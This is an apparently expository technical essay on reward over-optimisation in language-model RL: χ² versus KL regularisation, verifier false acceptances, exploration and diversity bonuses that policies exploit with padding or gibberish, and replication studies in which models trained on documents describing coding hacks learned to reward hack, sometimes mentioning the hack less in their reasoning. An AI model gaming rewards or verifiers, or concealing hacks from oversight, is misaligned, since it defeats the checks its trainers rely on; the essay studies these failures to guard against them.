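A learned reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. Huang, Zhan and colleagues analyse what happens elsewhere in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward r̂ on the reference model's responses. For any other policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|\hat r(y)-r(y)\big| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}, \qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

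(Their version concerns differences in reward between two responses, because comparisons determine only those differences.) This is a worst case, but a simple example reaches it. Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one response, which it overrates by 1 and which the reference model writes once in 10,000 samples. On the reference model's responses, ε is 0.01. For a policy that always gives the overrated response, C is 10,000 and the average error is 1.

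The usual protection is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving towards such responses. But the penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer under the reference model. Always giving a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β log(1/p). For p = 1/10,000 and β = 0.05, this is 0.46, which an undeserved reward of 1 more than offsets.

Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals C up to a constant shift and scale. Always giving the same response would then cost about 0.05 × 10,000, or 500. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with

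$$\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For large ratios the first term dominates, so the reward needed to produce a given ratio grows in proportion to the ratio rather than to its logarithm. The table shows how common one response becomes under the ideal policy if it earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0.

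| β | Starts at 1 in 10,000: KL / KL and χ² | Starts at 1 in a million: KL / KL and χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% / 0.016% | 0.00027% / 0.00016% |
| 0.1 | 69% / 0.088% | 2.2% / 0.00088% |
| 0.05 | 99.998% / 0.18% | 99.8% / 0.0018% |

The χ² term keeps the overrated response rare, but it also holds back a correct solution that starts at a probability of one in a million. The penalty depends on how unlikely a response was under the base model, not on whether its reward is accurate. At β = 0.05, the correct solution becomes only 18 times as common, whereas with the KL penalty alone it would have become the dominant response. Trainers who use the χ² term to guard against overrated responses therefore lose most of the benefit of exploration, at least until they have better data.

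### Pessimism with fixed data, optimism with fresh labels

χPO is an example of pessimism in the face of uncertainty, where the learner assumes the worst about responses that the data cover poorly. An example from the paper shows why this helps. The reference model writes a decent response, with a true reward of 0.5, half of the time. It writes an excellent one (reward 1) and a particular worthless one (reward 0) once in 2n samples each. The rest of its responses are also worthless. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither of the two rare responses appears in the data. The data then can't tell which of the two is excellent, and the fitted reward may pick the wrong one.

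If it does, the ideal policy under the KL penalty with β = 0.05 gives the worthless response 96% of the time. The policy's average true reward is 0.02, far below the reference model's 0.25. Adding the χ² penalty cuts the worthless response to 0.5% and raises the decent one to 99%, for an average true reward of about 0.5. A larger β would help DPO in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct another in which no value of β works.

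Their guarantee compares χPO with any policy π* and bounds the shortfall by a constant times

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where V_max limits the range of the rewards that the policies imply. Only the coverage of π* matters, whereas DPO's guarantee needs global coverage. With a limited dataset, the learner can therefore match any policy the data cover well. To match one that relies on a one-in-a-million response, it would need about a million times as many comparisons as to match the reference model itself.

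They tested χPO on summarising online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the usual setting, in the first row, χPO and DPO are within the margin of error of each other. χPO degrades much less when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak. However, the same β restrains χPO more than it restrains DPO, so part of the gap in the lower rows comes from χPO's stronger penalty.

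Optimism and pessimism can differ by a single sign. Several papers from 2024 tried to make DPO pessimistic by adding a term that raises the probability of the reference model's own responses. XPO subtracts essentially the same term. Subtracting it makes sense when fresh labels arrive in every round, because a false promise then costs a few bad samples before the labels expose it. With a fixed reward model nothing exposes it, and optimism sends the policy towards whichever response the model overrates most. (The pessimistic version isn't safe either. Huang and colleagues prove that it can still over-optimise unless the set of policies is convex, which isn't realistic for language models.)

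New labels correct only the errors that the labeller doesn't share. In Li and colleagues' experiments with optimistic bonuses, a reward model labelled the responses in every round. Its labels could correct the policy's predictions of the reward model's preferences, but if that model overrated a strange response, further rounds would repeat the mistake.

A wider search may produce strange responses that earn high rewards. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) collects findings that reward models overrate long answers, that trivial additions can win high scores from language models acting as judges, and that malformed text can fool the model-based verifiers used in RLVR. An entropy bonus can push a policy towards this kind of text, as *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) found in few-shot training. Incoherent text usually earns nothing and only wastes computation when the final answer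 is checked exactly, but a learned reward model may give it the highest reward of any text the policy can write.

### What verifiers wrongly accept

A verifier that compares a final answer with a known one makes far fewer errors than a reward model, but exploration concentrates on the questions where those few errors matter most. If a policy is right with probability p and the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability f, the share of accepted responses that are wrong is

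$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

If a verifier accepts one in every 10,000 wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.01% when the policy is right half the time, 1% when it is right once in 100 attempts, and 99% when it is right once in a million. A verifier that looks nearly perfect on ordinary training questions can therefore be almost useless on the hardest ones.

Verifier errors also do more harm when they are repeatable. A lucky guess on a question the policy never sees again only adds some noise to the update. But if the same kind of response can exploit a flaw on many questions, the policy learns to produce it, and the false acceptance rate rises during training. A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the verifier is sound, either. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which RLVR benefited even from noisy or spurious rewards.

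### Variety for its own sake

An exploration bonus is a second reward, and it can have errors of its own. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, train a policy to give varied answers to the same prompt. An embedding model turns each response in a group into a vector of length 1, and a matrix L records the similarity of every pair. The objective adds a multiple of the logarithm of L's determinant, which is large when the vectors point in many different directions. (In practice they add the identity matrix to L first, to keep the logarithm from becoming hugely negative.)

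The paper uses the determinant because responses can have a high average distance between them with little variety. Suppose four of eight vectors point one way and the other four point the opposite way. Their average distance, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, is 1.14, while eight vectors at right angles to one another would average only 1. The determinant of the similarity matrix L is 0 for the two clusters and 1 for the eight directions, so it correctly ranks the second set as more varied. The same problem with average distance appeared in a small experiment that asked the policy to recommend a city to travel to. When trained on average distance, the policy recommended mostly two cities, while training on the determinant produced a much wider range.

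A different problem arose in mathematics. When only a correct final answer earned the main reward, the policy raised its diversity score by adding irrelevant text after the answer, which made the responses different but kept them correct. A similarity filter didn't solve the problem, because the policy exploited that too. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the verifier for mathematics with a learned reward model, which discourages padding but reintroduces reward-model errors.

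In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use two simpler measures in their DIVER method. The first is a response's average difference in wording from the rest of the group, and the second is the share of its formulas that appear in no other response. The second is easy to inflate. A solution whose four formulas all appear in other responses scores 0, but adding 12 irrelevant formulas that no other response contains raises its score to 0.75.

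DIVER presents a theorem that its bonus can't change which policy is best. The theorem relies on potential-based shaping, an older technique that rewards each step by the change in some quantity. These rewards cancel over the whole episode only if the quantity ends at a fixed value. In DIVER it ends at the diversity of the finished response, as the paper's derivation shows, so the bonus doesn't cancel. With a bonus weight of 2 and no other safeguard, a wrong response with a diversity of 0.9 would earn 1.8 and a correct one with a diversity of 0.1 would earn 1.2. The protection has to come from DIVER's other measures, which clip the bonus, reduce it during training and give it only to correct answers.

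### Gates, caps and decay

The most common safeguard is to give a bonus only for correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with separate rewards for correctness and for desirable behaviours. By step 1,302, total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. *What Broke & Why* argues that changing the reward weights only shifts the problem instead of fixing it, and proposes counting the behavioural rewards only when the answer is correct. For tasks without a verifier, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a minimum quality score for each prompt, and responses that score below it get no bonus for being different. If a learned model supplies the quality score, the score can be wrong in the same ways as any other reward model's.

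A gate stops the policy from earning the bonus with varied nonsense, but as the padded mathematics answers show, it doesn't stop pointless variety in correct responses. It also depends on the verifier's verdict, and this can make a bonus favour hacks. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) scores each accepted response by how surprising its reasoning is to a frozen reference model, then standardises the scores within the accepted responses to the same prompt:

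$$R_{\text{novelty}} = R + \alpha\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right) \quad\text{for accepted responses}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts all eight rollouts in a group. Seven are ordinary correct solutions with the same surprise score s, and one is a hack that the reference model finds more surprising. Without the bonus, all eight would get the same reward, so their advantages would be zero. With α = 0.1, the hack gets a reward of 1.2 and each correct solution gets 0.96. After GRPO's normalisation, the hack has an advantage of +2.65 and each correct solution has −0.38. The hack's rarity is enough to make it the response the update favours most. With a frozen reference model, the hack also stays surprising however often the policy repeats it, although the bonus shrinks once most of the group uses it.

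Capping the bonus limits how strange a response has to be to earn all of it. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a response for being improbable under the current policy, and warn that without limits this would encourage improbable text of low quality. They use

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where B is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, κ sets the cap, and the weight ω_t usually falls during training. If wrong answers score 0, the cap is also 0, so the formula works as a correctness gate. If they score −1, a wrong answer can still earn part of the bonus.

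Decaying the bonus weight allows exploration early in training and leaves only the verifier's reward at the end, but it is a limited safeguard against reward hacking. In groups where every rollout gets the same verifier reward, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight, as it did for RepExp, so cutting it from 0.1 to 0.001 changes almost nothing. The bonus loses its effect only when the weight reaches zero or becomes so small that the constant in GRPO's denominator dominates. Adding the bonus after normalisation avoids this problem, but decay still removes only behaviours that only the bonus rewarded. If exploration has led the policy to a response that the verifier wrongly accepts, the verifier keeps rewarding it after the bonus has gone.

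No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to train the same language model with and without an exploration bonus and compare how often it hacks the reward. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) has a similar design. It compares an agent rewarded for exact-match answers with one that also earns 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch retrieved. Training without the bonus expanded the agent's abilities more, but a hardware conflict cut short the run with the bonus, and the comparison didn't measure whether the agent retrieved irrelevant documents to earn the bonus.

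The closest measurements come from image generation. In *GARDO* (2025), plain GRPO without a KL penalty scored well on the reward it was trained on but badly on other measures of image quality, which is a sign of hacking. A selective penalty that used disagreement between several reward models to measure uncertainty prevented most of this without slowing training, even when the paper's separate diversity term was left out. This approach is promising for language models too, since an ordinary KL penalty also penalizes unfamiliar responses whose reward is reliable.

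### Outside documents that describe hacks

The evidence on outside data is better. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack their coding environments during reinforcement learning also behaved badly in unrelated tests. In some runs, the models had been trained on documents describing the hacks before reinforcement learning began. Outsiders couldn't check this on Anthropic's models and environments, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion.

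About 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, blog posts and research papers, described three ways of cheating in coding tasks. Each model trained on these documents for two passes, about 150 million tokens in total, and then on ordinary instruction data. Finally, it trained with DAPO on programming problems in an environment deliberately left open to the three hacks. Passing the tests earned 4 points and following the required format earned 1. The prompts didn't mention the hacks, and there was no KL penalty.

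Training on the documents taught the models about the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned one of the three hacks 25% to 30% of the time, up from 0% to 7% before. But without hints, they cheated in only a very small share of attempts, and the original models never cheated. Reinforcement learning then made cheating common in both Olmo models, with both random seeds. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in this setting.

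| How the model learned about the hacks | Olmo models | GPT-OSS models |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before reinforcement learning | Learned to hack | Didn't learn to hack |
| Description in the prompt, with a request not to use it | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

A few runs with a KL penalty in the second row were exceptions. The documents contained no worked solutions to the training problems, so a description of a behaviour can be enough to bring it within reach of on-policy training, though it was not enough for the GPT-OSS models. This may be because they had already been through OpenAI's post-training when they were given the documents, while the Olmo models had not, but the models differ in many other ways.

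The study lacks a control in which models train in the vulnerable environment without the documents. The researchers instead compared their hacking models with models trained in the same way in an environment where the hacks were disabled. This helps isolate the effect of hacking on later behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a model would find the hacks unaided. The original models' hacking rate was zero, so the documents are the likely cause of the hacking, but a model trained for long enough without them might eventually have found a hack.

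The wider effects were uneven. Golechha and colleagues averaged several misalignment tests into one score, which reached 10.0% and 12.8% in the two runs of the smaller Olmo model and 5.7% and 6.3% in those of the larger one. Most of the increase came from a single test, and for the smaller model the increase wasn't clearly larger than in the run without hacks. Training on the documents had already raised the score of the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen this in their models.

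A KL penalty didn't reliably prevent hacking. With descriptions in the prompt, the models learned to hack under most of the penalty weights tested, from 0 to 0.02, and they learned faster at lower weights. This may be because the penalty was small compared with the reward. Even if the reference model hacked only once in a million attempts, a model that always hacked would incur a penalty of 0.02 × 13.8, or about 0.28, against a reward of 4 for passing the tests. This comparison is rough because DAPO rescales rewards. In one pair of runs, the smaller Olmo model hacked about as often with the penalty as without it, but with the penalty it mentioned the hack less often in its written reasoning. If that holds more generally, a weak penalty could make hacking harder to notice.

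Changing the instructions didn't prevent the hacking either. The model learned to hack under all six versions of the system prompt, which ranged from asking it to hack to telling it not to. It learned soonest when asked to hack and latest when told not to.

The experiment shows that using covering data to supply knowledge before reinforcement learning works for bad behaviour much as it does for good. It provides little evidence about exploration bonuses, because no run used one. DAPO's higher clipping limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow faster, but the researchers didn't compare it with the usual limit.

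### Filtering, relabelling and better verifiers

The obvious response to documents like these is to filter them out. That should be easy when whole documents are about cheating, as they were here, and harder when a hack appears in passing in an ordinary discussion of software testing. The experiment used only synthetic documents in that stage, so it doesn't show how few of them would be enough, or how much of the effect would remain if a filter missed 1% of them. Expert solutions need a different filter. Checking them with the training verifier, as LUFFY's dataset did with final answers, removes only the errors the verifier can detect, so those the policy could later exploit remain in the data.

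Relabelling new responses can be practical if the checker looks only at surprising successes. In the example with 10,000 questions, the run produces 3.2 million rollouts, but the verifier accepts only about 323, of which 3 are correct. A person could read all of those before they are used in an update. If exploration makes both correct and incorrect accepted responses 100 times as common, there are about 32,300 to read, of which 320 are correct. Each correct solution still takes about 101 checks, but the total number of checks grows as the search widens. The checker also has to examine the reasoning, because checking only the final answer would pass an answer that the policy had copied from a hint, as can happen in RGPO.

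A stronger verifier reduces the number of false successes. To make correct solutions the majority in this example, its false acceptance rate would have to fall from one in 10,000 to below one in a million. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million wrong responses with no false acceptances, and those responses would have to resemble what the policy will write after exploration has changed it. If two verifiers each accepted one wrong response in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong response only once in 100 million. But two sets of tests often miss the same unusual case, and two language models trained on similar text may overrate the same response.
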